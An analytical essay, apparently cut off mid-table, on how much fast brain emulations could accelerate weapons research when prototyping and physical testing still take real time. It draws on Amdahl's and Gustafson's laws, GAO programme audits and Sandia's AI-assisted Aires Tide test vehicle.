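# Physical Testing as the Limit on Weapons Research by Fast Brain Emulations

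## Brain emulations, weapons programmes and the question of speed

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. Nobody has built one. If engineers did, and it ran many times faster than a living brain, a team of emulated scientists could do years of thinking in days. Governments would probably want that for weapons research. But somebody would still have to build prototypes, fly them, break them and check whether they still work after storage, and those steps take as long as the materials and machines require. Informed people disagree widely about how much this testing would slow a programme whose scientists think so fast. Some expect decades of military progress within a few years, while others think that experiments will continue to limit the pace.

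### What an emulation would be

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the standard account, in which researchers scan the structure of one brain in detail, then write software so faithful to it that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. It distinguishes emulation, which reproduces both a system's outward results and their internal causes, from simulation, which reproduces only the results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, while an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

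Sandberg and Bostrom also suppose that the builders need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but need not understand how the brain produces intelligence. An emulated missile engineer would therefore have the original's training, memory and judgement. Emulation would increase the amount of engineering work that could be done without making the engineer any cleverer.

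Brain emulation can add to the quantity of thought by running one mind faster or by running many copies at once. A hundred copies at human speed and one copy at a hundred times human speed both deliver a hundred person-years of thought per calendar year, but they suit different work. Copies help when a job can be divided, such as checking a thousand drawings or exploring rival designs side by side, but only speed shortens a long argument in which each step depends on the last.

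Running emulations faster or making more copies of them does not shorten the wait for a physical process. For a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, a three-week wait for a metal casting would feel like 57 years. It could work on other designs in the meantime, but it would still not know how this one behaves. Copies would generate more designs than a workshop could build or a test range could try. It therefore helps to divide research into *cognitive work* (design, analysis, programming, planning, reading results) and *physical steps* (building, flying, firing, heating, ageing), whose duration depends on materials or machines. Emulations speed up cognitive work directly, but they can carry out physical steps only through people or robots.

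### How far off, how fast and how expensive

Simulations have already reached the size of a human brain. In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues described in *CerebroSim* a run with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer. The team inferred the large-scale wiring from magnetic resonance imaging, which cannot resolve single synapses, and drew the connection strengths at random, so the model does not reproduce any particular person's brain. To save memory, the software can discard the synapses and regenerate them from a random-number formula when it needs them. The connections never change, so the model cannot learn, and such a formula cannot store a person's memories or skills.

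Researchers still lack the data to emulate a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues set out minimum criteria for an emulation, including an accurate map of all the connections, diverse cell types, and wiring that grows and prunes itself. They scored existing models of worms, fish, flies, mice and humans on ten dimensions, and none did well on all of them. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre. Of its roughly 16,000 identified cells, people had fully checked 104. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that a new Stanford project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain still has to collect its data, which will take five years.

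In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the physician Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, guesses that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He calls these numbers optimistic and says the cost could easily be ten times higher and the work could take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because their builders will pool data from many brains. A generic emulation would not have a weapons engineer's experience.

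Early emulations would probably also be slow. Schons describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University that covered all 86 billion neurons, but with far fewer synapses than a real brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). It ran at 1/120 of biological speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. He estimates that a human-scale model built from the simplest possible neurons would need 20,000 GPUs and would still spend much of its time moving data. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per GPU per hour, the model would cost $40,000 an hour to run, and each hour may produce less than an hour of thought.

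Small brain models can run much faster than biological speed. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of about 77,000 neurons, roughly a millionth of the number in a human brain, at a record 22.7 times biological speed. They report that brain modellers hope to reach 100 times. The simulation ran on four chips, and spreading it over eight reduced the speed to 15.6 times at best, because the chips have to keep exchanging signals.

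The same difficulty gets worse at the scale of a whole brain. A simulator that advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond must finish each step in one microsecond to run a hundred times faster than real time. On the supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used, a single hop across the network takes 1.07 microseconds. Scheduling can hide part of this delay, because signals between distant regions of a real brain also take many steps to arrive, and purpose-built hardware might do much better. No measurement so far shows a human-scale model running even in real time. A speedup of a hundred or a thousand times is therefore an assumption, but it is useful for asking what would still slow weapons research if thinking took almost no time.

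### The steps of a weapons programme

What would be left depends on what a programme consists of. In outline, it runs through eight steps.

1. **Research.** Scientists find out whether an effect or a material could be useful at all, mostly in laboratories and on small samples.
2. **Design.** Engineers turn a military requirement into drawings, specifications and software.
3. **Simulation.** Analysts run computer models to predict how the design will behave and to discard bad versions before anyone builds them.
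4. **Prototype.** Workshops and suppliers make the first working examples.
5. **Developmental test.** The programme's engineers fly, fire, shake and heat the prototypes to see whether they meet the specification.
6. **Operational test.** Ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as safety allows.
7. **Qualification.** The responsible authorities collect formal proof that the materials, the parts and the whole weapon meet their requirements and can be relied on.
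8. **Production.** Factories build small batches, then larger ones.

Real programmes are less orderly than this. Qualification of a material may begin before the design is finished, and factories often start work while tests are still going on. Most importantly, engineers repeat steps. When a prototype fails in flight, they study the data, change the design, then build and fly again, a pattern known as the test-fix-test cycle. Design and simulation are almost entirely cognitive work, but every other step also involves waiting. A flight test lasting a few minutes takes months of planning and analysis, and the vehicle has to be built first.

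### Decades of progress in a few years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest recent case that AI could speed up weapons development in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He writes about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best human scientists, and imagines billions of automated researchers working day and night. They could quickly take a country through decades of progress in military technology. He asks readers to picture the twentieth century's military inventions packed into less than ten years, with armies going from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that.

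Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead would be worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. Attackers would normally want three or five times as many troops as dug-in defenders like the Iraqis, but the American-led coalition barely matched their numbers. It won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years that included guided munitions, early stealth, better sensors and tank sights with a longer range at night and through dust. Iraq could have understood all of this technology. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

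The example is fairly good evidence of the value of a lead, although training and Iraqi mistakes also shaped the result. It doesn't show how quickly anyone can gain one, because the coalition's aircraft and bombs had gone through years of development, testing and production before the war began. To open a gap of 20 to 30 years in one to three, a country would have to move at roughly seven to thirty times the ordinary pace, and keep that up until the equipment was in the hands of troops, not just while designing it.

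Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or "the many frictions that could slow things down". As a partial answer, he expects AI to solve robotics, after which robot factories would multiply and turn out weapons in enormous numbers. This claim is about physical steps and is separate from the claim about research. Fast thinkers might design the robots quickly, but somebody would still have to build and debug the first generation at the speed of existing workshops.

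### "Thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly put the opposing view early, in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. Thinkism is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by itself. He was criticising a scenario then popular among people who expected a sudden technological takeoff. In that scenario, a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power in hours, works out how to design proteins in a few hours more, emails orders to laboratories and, two days later, has a device that can build advanced nanotechnology.

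Kelly replies that "thinking is only part of science; maybe even a small part". He argues that reading the existing literature will not reveal how a cell ages, because the necessary data do not exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years to produce them. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He also anticipates the objection that a fast mind could experiment inside a computer. The model may run quickly, but people must still test it against the real system, which does not speed up.

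Part of the scenario he attacked has since come true, as AI systems now predict protein shapes in minutes. They learned to do this from shapes that laboratories had measured over decades, so the example supports both sides.

Kelly's argument is sound against the claim that everything changes the day after a superhuman mind appears. It does not show that progress would stay near its present rate, and Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly. His examples also come from fields that lack basic data, whereas many weapons rest on physics that engineers understand well. Aschenbrenner speaks of years rather than days, so the two could both be right if the physical steps in a weapons programme are short, few or easy to run in parallel. They disagree about the size of these factors, which neither of them estimates.

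Both men write about artificial minds in general, but their dispute also applies to emulations, because a physical test takes just as long whatever kind of mind is waiting for the result. Emulations test Kelly's point more cleanly than superintelligence does. They would be faster and more numerous than today's engineers but not wiser, so nobody could argue that they would have insights beyond human reach. The researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have answered the bottleneck argument by arguing that a superintelligence might need fewer experiments than people do.

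### An estimate that almost nobody has made

Numbers are also lacking for technologies other than weapons. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, identifies two claims in forecasts of extreme technology after the automation of AI research. The first is that AI systems will improve very quickly once they do AI research themselves, which Epoch's researchers have studied and find quite plausible. The second is that enough such systems could build things like molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a couple of years. Almost nobody has worked out how hard any particular one of these would be to develop.

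Epoch's remedy is to pick one technology, define it concretely, state the assumptions about AI (how many workers, how fast they think, what machines they control), and then estimate how long the work would take. The only public example Epoch could think of was Damon Binder's study of energy production, which designs a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and finds that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. Epoch lists weapons among the neglected subjects, along with giant structures in space.

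They answer the complaint that such exercises are hopeless with cases where they worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. They admit that they picked successes. A more serious problem here, where the length of that delay is what matters, is that these calculations showed what was possible but gave little indication of how many engines would blow up during development.

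Their answer to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence is stronger. It assumes only a billion AIs as good as top human experts. If those AIs could build the technology in a few years, smarter ones could too. If they could not, the argument has at least identified the ability on which the outcome depends. Fast emulations fit this case almost exactly, so they are a convenient assumption when analysing a weapons programme, even if nobody ever builds them.

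How much fast brain emulations could speed up a weapons programme depends on how much of the calendar time physical steps take up, how many tests the weapon needs, and how far those tests can be shortened, overlapped or replaced. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, uses these quantities to set a limit on the whole programme's speedup (its old duration divided by its new one). Nobody can observe them in a world of fast emulations, so they have to be estimated from present-day evidence.

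Engineering teams that already use AI offer the closest view of what happens when cognitive work speeds up but physical work does not, though their AI tools are not emulations and their organisations still run at a human pace. Defence programme records give real durations and test counts, but they mix physical delays with budget disputes and slow paperwork, which fast thinkers might reduce. Economists have tried to measure how easily thought substitutes for experiments in research, but the ratio of the two varied little in their data, and a thousandfold rise in thought would lie well outside that range. The end of nuclear test explosions is the nearest thing to a deliberate trial, because weapons laboratories lost their most important physical test and had to rely on computer models, smaller experiments and the results of earlier explosions.

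## Amdahl's law applied to a weapons programme

### From computers to a formula

Amdahl's law began as an argument about how to build computers. By the 1960s many engineers believed single processors were reaching their limits and progress would come from joining many of them together. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, replied that some of a computer's work must be done one step at a time. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary use were "housekeeping", which managed data rather than calculating with it. This share had barely changed in ten years. He thought a specialised machine might halve the housekeeping but would almost certainly not cut it to a third. Extra processors could not speed up this work, so they would make a computer at most five to seven times faster.

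Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the reasoning fits on one line. Call the old duration of a job 1. Let f be the share of that time that somebody finds a way to speed up, and let s be how many times faster that part becomes. The accelerated part now takes f/s, while the rest still takes 1 − f. The speedup is the old duration divided by the new one:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero, and the speedup approaches a ceiling:

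ceiling = 1 / (1 − f)

If nobody can speed up a fifth of the work, f is 0.8 and the ceiling is 5, the lower end of Amdahl's range.

The overall speedup gets close to its ceiling quickly. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from chip design. Engineers spend 20% of a project writing design code, and an AI system that writes it 20 times faster makes the whole project 1.235 times faster. An infinitely fast system would make it 1.25 times faster.

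Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly the same factor. By the same reasoning, a weapons laboratory would waste money on faster thinkers unless it also paid for faster workshops.

### A fictional ten-year programme

Suppose that a weapons programme takes 120 months and that each step starts only when the last one ends. All the numbers are fictional. Scientists and engineers spend 50 months on cognitive work. Waiting for decisions, such as budget approvals and formal reviews, takes another 25 months. Physical steps take the remaining 45 months, or 37.5% of the total: 20 for building prototypes, 15 for testing them and 10 for work on materials.

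| Months spent on | Today | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking and decisions 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Waiting for decisions | 25 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Physical steps | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 120 | 70.5 | 45.75 |
| Speedup | 1 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Emulations that think 100 times faster finish the 50 months of cognitive work in about two weeks, but the programme still takes nearly six years. Whether decisions speed up as well is a political question. Emulated staff could write the briefing papers in minutes, but if a government insists on human reviewers who work at their usual pace, the overall speedup can never exceed 1.71 (120 divided by 70). If the government lets emulations review and approve the work, the programme takes 45.75 months, more than 98% of which is physical steps, and the maximum speedup rises to 2.67 (120 divided by 45).

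Nobody knows how fast the emulations would be, but their exact speed makes little difference here. At only 10 times human speed, the programme would take 52.5 months, a speedup of 2.3. Starting from 100 times human speed, an increase to 1,000 times would save about three weeks and infinite speed would save 0.75 months, whereas cutting a tenth off the physical steps would save 4.5 months.

The formula also gives the time that a given speedup leaves for physical steps. Aschenbrenner's scenario of a rapid military lead needs roughly seven to thirty times the ordinary pace. Even if thinking and decisions took no time, speeding up a 120-month programme sevenfold would leave only 17 months for physical steps, and speeding it up thirtyfold would leave four.

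### A guess for aviation

The engineering researcher Karthik Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applied the same formula to real fields in 2025. He divides the things that slow science and engineering into five kinds:

- deep intelligence, such as the insight behind a new theory
- routine work, such as cleaning data and writing simple code
- experiments and data
- infrastructure and capital, such as telescopes and factories
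- verification and regulation, such as safety certificates for aircraft

AI mainly helps with intelligence and routine work, and with parts of experiments and verification. Duraisamy supposes that AI could address about 90% of what slows people down in pure mathematics, so a tenfold speedup is plausible. In commercial aviation he puts the share at perhaps 30%. Even perfect AI would then make the work only about 1.4 times faster (1/0.7), because manufacturers must still build prototypes, fly thousands of hours of tests, satisfy regulators and set up production lines.

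Aviation is the closest of Duraisamy's examples to weapons, but the 30% is a guess, and it includes retraining pilots and replacing whole fleets as well as developing an aircraft. A weapons programme that ends with the first production batch would avoid most of that retraining and replacement, and a government in a hurry could waive some of the certification. Duraisamy calls his analysis simplistic and accepts that enough intelligence might change the proportions, for instance by producing tools that remove physical bottlenecks.

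### The sealed room

All these calculations assume that fast thinkers work on a single project and sit idle during its physical steps. The essayist Gwern, in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, considers what else they might do. He starts with a chamber from the Japanese cartoon series Dragon Ball Z, in which two people live through a year while one day passes outside. That is a speedup of 365 times, but the door opens only once per outside day. Until then, the occupants can't send a message, order a part or ask an expert, so a researcher whose hard drive fails must do without it for the rest of the year.

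Gwern finds surprisingly few good uses for the chamber. Hedge funds might send in analysts to get ahead of their rivals. Google might send in its Android programmers, who would come out a day later with a year's worth of new code. Their colleagues would still have to test it, review it and deliver it to users, so Amdahl's law would apply, because the chamber can't speed up the work done outside it.

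Gwern gives four reasons why an emulation running at 365 times human speed would escape most of the chamber's limits. It can communicate with the outside world while it works, and when replies are slow it can switch to another task or slow itself down. It draws on ordinary power stations and chip factories, so it does not need a year's supplies in a sealed room. Its abilities are less fixed than a person's, because software offers options that a living brain does not. It doesn't age, so it could earn a dozen doctorates without using up the best years of its life. Gwern suspects that people who doubt the value of fast minds are picturing the sealed room.

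These are good answers to the problems of isolation, upkeep and ageing, but none of them shortens a flight test. The ability to switch tasks matters most for weapons because it would let a team run more programmes at once, though the first missile would be ready no sooner. The chamber would be more useful than an emulation in one respect, because it speeds up matter as well as thought. Gwern notes that a manufacturer could leave a product inside and watch it age by a year every day. An emulation studying how a weapon keeps in storage could not speed up its ageing in this way.

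### When the formula holds

The formula gives the right ceiling for a weapons programme only under certain conditions. Five of them concern the work itself.

1. Somebody knows the physical share. The ceiling is 2.67 when the share is 37.5%, but it rises to 5 at 20% and falls to 1.67 at 60%. The title of a 2026 essay about AI in the professions, *AI's most important number has never been measured*, would suit weapons research too.
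2. The programme needs as many tests as before. Better analysis between flights might reduce the number, and bolder designs might increase it.
3. Nothing can stand in for a test. Simulations already replace some tests, so the question is how many more they could replace.
4. Physical steps take as long as they used to. Night shifts, extra machines or robots could shorten some of them.
5. The programme ends with the same weapon.

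Relaxing the fourth condition can change the result a great deal. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, work through a hypothetical medical project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of experiments. Thinking 100 times faster cuts it from 36 months to 12.2, a speedup of about 3. If robots also speed up the experiments 25 times, except for three months in which cells or animals have to grow, the project takes 3.6 months, a speedup of 10. The three months of growth, 8% of the original project, make up 83% of the shortened one.

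The factor of 25 comes from the upper end of published laboratory results, and seven of the eight senior researchers the team consulted thought it too high for carrying out experiments. It would be even harder to apply to weapons. Hebenstreit and colleagues point out that laboratory robots gain mostly by handling many samples in parallel and working around the clock. This raises throughput, the number of experiments completed in a given period, more than it cuts latency, the time each one takes. Weapons engineers benefit less from higher throughput because they usually need one result soon, such as why the last prototype broke up in flight.

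### More ambitious projects

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, John Gustafson (1988) disputed the fifth condition, that the end product stays the same. At Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, his team ran three programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The programs calculated stresses in a beam, the movement of surface waves and an unstable fluid flow. Their sequential parts took between 0.4% and 0.8% of the time on a single processor, so Amdahl's formula implied speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but the team measured 1,016 to 1,021.

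They managed this by making the problems bigger. Gustafson observed that outside academic research almost nobody takes a problem that suited one processor and runs it on a thousand. People with more computing power choose a finer grid or more time steps, until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel work grows with the machine, while sequential chores such as loading the program take roughly as long as before. He therefore held the running time constant and asked how long a single processor would have needed for the enlarged job. If N is the number of processors and q is the sequential share of the running time on the large machine, then:

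scaled speedup = N − (N − 1) × q

Suppose the government still allows the fictional weapons programme 120 months, of which physical steps take 45. Emulations working 100 times faster do 7,500 months' worth of thinking and deciding in the other 75 months. Today's staff would need 7,545 months, or about 629 years, for the whole job. The scaled speedup is 63, compared with 2.6 when the programme aims to finish the same weapon as soon as possible.

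The two results are consistent. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (Lu, 2026) shows that Gustafson's formula turns into Amdahl's if the accelerated share grows with the job. In the enlarged programme, physical steps would make up only 0.6% of the work at today's speeds, but they would still take 45 months.

Gustafson's objection is persuasive about how people behave, since a defence ministry given a thousand times more engineering effort would surely ask for a better missile as well as an earlier one. But the figure of 63 measures how much thinking goes into the weapon, and nobody knows how much that would improve it. The ten-thousandth design study may add very little. Gustafson also assumed that the sequential part stays the same size as the problem grows. That was reasonable for loading a program, but a more ambitious weapon often needs new materials and more flights, so its physical steps would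 probably grow too. A better weapon that takes ten years to arrive is also of little use to a country that fears war within five.

The extra capacity could also be used to take on more routine problems in the same time, an idea that *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) draws from Gustafson's law for AI-assisted work in general. For a weapons laboratory, that could mean running many modest programmes side by side. Wang warns that AI systems can produce more chip designs than the available tools and engineers can check, and test ranges could become overloaded in the same way. If a range can fly only 12 missiles a year, a thirteenth design is of no use until engineers have an easier way to discard the bad ones. Somebody also has to divide the extra thinking into separate tasks and combine the results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats this ability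 as a separate limit that could hold research back even when researchers are plentiful.

### The longest chain

In the fictional programme, each step also waits for the one before. Real programmes overlap their steps, so adding up the effort can give the wrong speedup. Suppose a workshop needs 12 months to build a prototype, and engineers spend nine of those months writing its flight software. Thinking makes up nine of the 21 months of work, so the formula seems to allow a speedup of up to 1.75. But instant software would save no time, because the workshop would still need 12 months.

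The US Navy met this problem when it planned Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile. Its *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report* (1958) shows the programme as a network of events joined by arrows that stand for tasks. The tasks included "intellectual activity" as well as physical work, and engineers estimated how long each would take. In the report's worked example, one event has to wait for two chains of tasks, one expected to finish in week 58 and the other in week 85. The event can't happen before week 85, so speeding up the shorter chain would gain nothing. The planners called the longest chain through the whole network "the critical path". If a task on it slips, the end of the programme slips by a similar amount.

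The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, tells managers in *Ten Best Practices* that the critical path determines the earliest date on which a programme can finish. Other tasks have some "float", so they can run late without delaying the end. In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, Kelley and Walker (1959) developed a similar method for engineering projects at the chemical company du Pont and included the cost of speeding up work. Managers can usually shorten a job by spending more on it, but only down to a limit that Kelley and Walker called its "crash duration". Even with unlimited money, a physical step in a weapons programme would take at least this long.

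The critical path can also move when thinking speeds up. If the Navy's 85-week chain were design work that emulations could finish in days, and the 58-week chain were workshop time, the event could still not happen before week 58. The gain would be 27 weeks instead of nearly 85. The minimum length of a real programme therefore depends on which physical steps have to wait for others. Ten test flights of different components may add only a few weeks if they are flown in parallel, but ten flights in a test-fix-test cycle add the full time of every build and every flight.

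## Where the time in weapons programmes goes

In the fictional programme, physical steps took 37.5% of the calendar, and that share set the highest possible speedup. Real programmes publish dates for their start, first flight and delivery, but not how the time between them was split among thinking, testing and waiting. Researchers have to infer the physical share from official records of large, slow programmes and from a few small projects that went unusually fast.

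### What a delay consists of

A real programme, like the fictional one, spends its time on cognitive work, physical steps and waiting for decisions. Those decisions include approving budgets, completing reviews, settling requirements and signing contracts.

Official explanations of delays often mix these causes together. Suppose a missile breaks up in flight because engineers misjudged the load on a fin. They find the mistake in one month, the workshop needs four months to make a new fin, and a review board takes three to approve another flight. The programme would probably blame the whole eight months on a failed test, which sounds like a physical cause, but only the four months spent making the fin were physical work.

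### Twelve years to a first delivery

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal auditor, has unusually good access to American weapons programmes. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) covers 104 of the Department of Defense's costliest programmes, with a combined cost of more than $2.4 trillion. Of these, 75 are ordinary major programmes, 23 follow a faster route, and six had not yet formally chosen a route. The auditors collected official schedules, sent a questionnaire to 72 programmes and interviewed officials.

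The expected time for a major programme to deliver a first capability has risen to just over 12 years. This period runs from the programme's formal start to "initial operational capability", which usually means that some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. It excludes much of the early research and much of the production.

The 12-year figure is also partly a forecast. The 43 programmes that had already delivered took 132 months on average, or 11 years, while 17 that had not yet delivered expected to take 149 months. Pooling the two groups gives an average of about 11 years and five months, so the 12-year figure seems to describe programmes still under way. GAO expects the figure to rise, because eight programmes had postponed tests, reviews or production decisions without moving their delivery dates, and six others had no current delivery date.

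The sample leans towards large and slow projects, such as submarines, bombers and satellites, and leaves out classified programmes. A small missile or drone might take much less time.

Programme offices gave GAO reasons for delay that included immature technology, software faults and poor test results. GAO also blames programmes for fixing requirements years in advance and then working through design, construction and testing in a rigid sequence. But it does not add up the months lost to each cause or measure the share due to physical work. A programme office could measure this fairly easily by recording each week which task was holding up the rest.

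Individual cases suggest that much of the time is spent on things other than physical work. The control system for the newest GPS satellites, known as OCX, is mainly software and has no airframe to build or fly. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on it before a senior official recommended cancelling it in late 2025. Auditors found in 2019 that the developers were not acting on feedback from users and that the list of unsolved problems was growing. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate from 20 ships to two after years of design changes. Faster engineers might have helped both programmes, but only if someone had settled what they should build.

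Staffing causes delays that emulations could remove almost completely. Forty of 48 programmes reported workforce problems, such as staff cuts or difficulty hiring. One said it takes eight months to a year to recruit someone from outside government, get them a security clearance and train them enough to be useful. Copying an emulated engineer who already had the knowledge would take far less time, although the security authorities might object to the copies.

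Some delays that look physical have other causes. The Army's hypersonic missile programme delivered its second battery at least six months late because missing, inconsistent or unclear work instructions had created a bottleneck on the production line. The Navy's plan to put a missile from the same line on a destroyer also slipped, partly for the same reason. Fast emulations could have written better instructions, but once the missiles were late, the factory still had to build them.

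### Programmes that were meant to be quick

If paperwork caused most of the delay, a route with less of it should produce weapons much sooner. The Department of Defense has had such a route since 2018, the "middle tier of acquisition", for equipment that is ready enough to prototype or field within five years.

GAO sees growing evidence that the route does not deliver usable weapons any faster. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with several immature technologies. GAO counts most technologies as mature only at level 7 of a nine-level readiness scale, which roughly means that a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some of these programmes started with technologies at level 3 or 4, which had worked only in a laboratory. Seven of the eight still on the route have immature technologies today.

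The F-15EX, an updated version of a fighter that first flew in the 1970s, reached full-rate production within five years, and its main technologies were already mature. The plan to put new engines on the B-52 bomber has been slower, even though the engines are adapted commercial models. The Air Force used the rapid route to make a "virtual prototype" and moved to the ordinary route in December 2023, before development of the full system had started. It now expects to need seven more years, for a total of 14.

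This is evidence that bureaucracy does not explain everything. A quicker procedure does not supply the knowledge that an immature technology lacks, and getting that knowledge usually means building something and trying it. But the comparison has serious flaws, because programme managers chose the rapid route for some very ambitious projects, and poor planning may also delay programmes on that route by years. The auditors recommend letting only mature technologies into such programmes and developing the rest separately. That would shorten the programmes' official duration, but maturing the technology would still take months of work.

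### Testing late and in sequence

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports an average time of about 12 years for 79 major programmes in June 2025, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in May 2019. Casting metal took no longer in 2025 than in 2019, so physical steps explain the increase only if newer weapons need more of them. That is possible, since weapons have become more complicated and the list of programmes changes each year. But it seems more likely that much of the increase came from software, management and the disruption of those years.

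Programmes often blame delays on problems found during testing. The auditors reply that testing is often only the "canary in the coal mine". Managers win approval with optimistic assumptions about a weapon's performance, and the tests then show that the assumptions were wrong. Testing traditionally starts after the requirements and most of the design are fixed, so these problems are found when changes are expensive.

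People add further waiting around the tests:

- Air Force testers depend on programme officials to buy models and data from the contractor. In some cases the negotiations took an extra year.
- Air Force officials said that testers traditionally did not share their findings until somebody had signed the final report, which left a gap between finding a fault and fixing it.
- Navy testers said that many programmes put off testing while they deal with other problems.

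The Department of Defense and the Navy objected that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO replied that it had not meant to, and clarified that delays come from a combination of factors, including technical problems that programmes discover late.

The length of the test phase on a schedule is therefore a poor measure of the time spent on physical testing, because the phase also includes redesign, negotiation and paperwork. Emulated analysts could read the data from a flight before the recovery crew had finished its work, and they might have caught some of the faults earlier by analysing the design. They would be less useful in the year-long negotiation over data. A contractor that withholds its models is usually protecting its business, and both sides might hire emulated lawyers without reaching agreement any sooner.

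### Aires Tide

It can be easier to see where the time goes in a small project than in a large programme, where many causes are mixed together. Aires Tide is a cone-shaped test vehicle, 11 feet (3.4 metres) tall, that the US nuclear weapons laboratories built to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would meet on the way to its target. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, a team from Sandia, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and a government factory in Kansas City designed, built and tested several vehicles from scratch between October 2025 and March 2026. Sandia says this took five months and would normally take about two years.

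The AI worked mainly on design. It helped to choose the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including where to put sensors and power connections, and to make the vehicle withstand heat and stress. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explains in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that engineers normally set up each version of a design by hand and evaluate it. His team instead connected the AI to its simulation software. An engineer could then ask for a structure that held the payload in a certain place without getting too hot, and the AI would run the simulations, compare the results and offer a range of options.

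Brandon Williams, who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the American stockpile, calls the model a "frontier commercial AI model" that the laboratories ran on classified computers. SIGNAL Media lists "OpenAI Version 3" among the tools. This is probably o3, the reasoning model that Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) put on its Venado supercomputer that August. Companies have released much stronger models since, so a similar team might now finish the design work sooner.

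On 19 May 2026 the team released a half-scale version, smaller than the cone in the photographs, from a balloon over Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah. NNSA (2026) reports two successful flight tests that month, both from 32,000 feet, about the height at which airliners cruise. The engineers recovered one of the two vehicles for study. The 11-foot metal version went on public display in Washington, and none of the official accounts describes it flying. A fall from 32,000 feet is also far gentler than the journey that the vehicle is meant to measure.

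### What filled the five months

Printing took very little of the time. The machine made the fuselage as seven pieces, nested inside one another so it could print them all at once, and workers then separated and assembled them. Sandia National Laboratories says printing took less than six days, and Turner says four or five. Six days is about 4% of five months.

The 4% doesn't cover all the physical work. The team also printed a carbon-fibre prototype in January, and made, assembled and tested smaller versions, partly in Sandia's wind tunnels. The metal version came from a manufacturing centre that opened only in February. So the team had a design good enough for a first prototype after about three months, and much of the remaining time probably went on making and testing things. Turner also mentions the non-physical difficulty of getting laboratories in different places to share design files.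 Sandia has published no diary of the project, so the five months can't be divided more finely.

The published figures for the gain differ because they measure different things. Sandia's figures of five months against two years give a speedup of 4.8, and the five months cover design, construction and ground testing. Aerospace Testing International reported that engineers "designed, built and flight-tested" the vehicle in five months, but the drop came in May, roughly seven months after the start. If Sandia's two years also include a flight, the speedup measured to the drop is a little over three. NNSA announced that the product was 15 times cheaper and "seven times faster than traditional manufacturing", and Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) repeated the figures. NNSA gives no durations for the factor of seven, which may refer to making the vehicle rather than the whole project,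 since a Sandia manager also used the factor of 15 when talking about producing vehicles in weeks.

The biggest obstacle to using Aires Tide as evidence is that the team changed two things at once. AI sped up the design, and a large metal printer replaced ordinary manufacturing, which Turner says would have taken "forever". The team found that its industrial partners could not print the fuselage at the size and speed it needed, so the new government centre was essential. Suppose the old process had contained either a lot of workshop time or very little. Both of these fictional versions fit the same public figures:

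| Months | Workshop-heavy | Thinking-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Old process: thinking | 12 | 20 |
| Old process: building and testing | 12 | 4 |
| Aires Tide: thinking | 3 | 3 |
| Aires Tide: building and testing | 2 | 2 |
| Instant thinking, old workshop | 12 | 4 |
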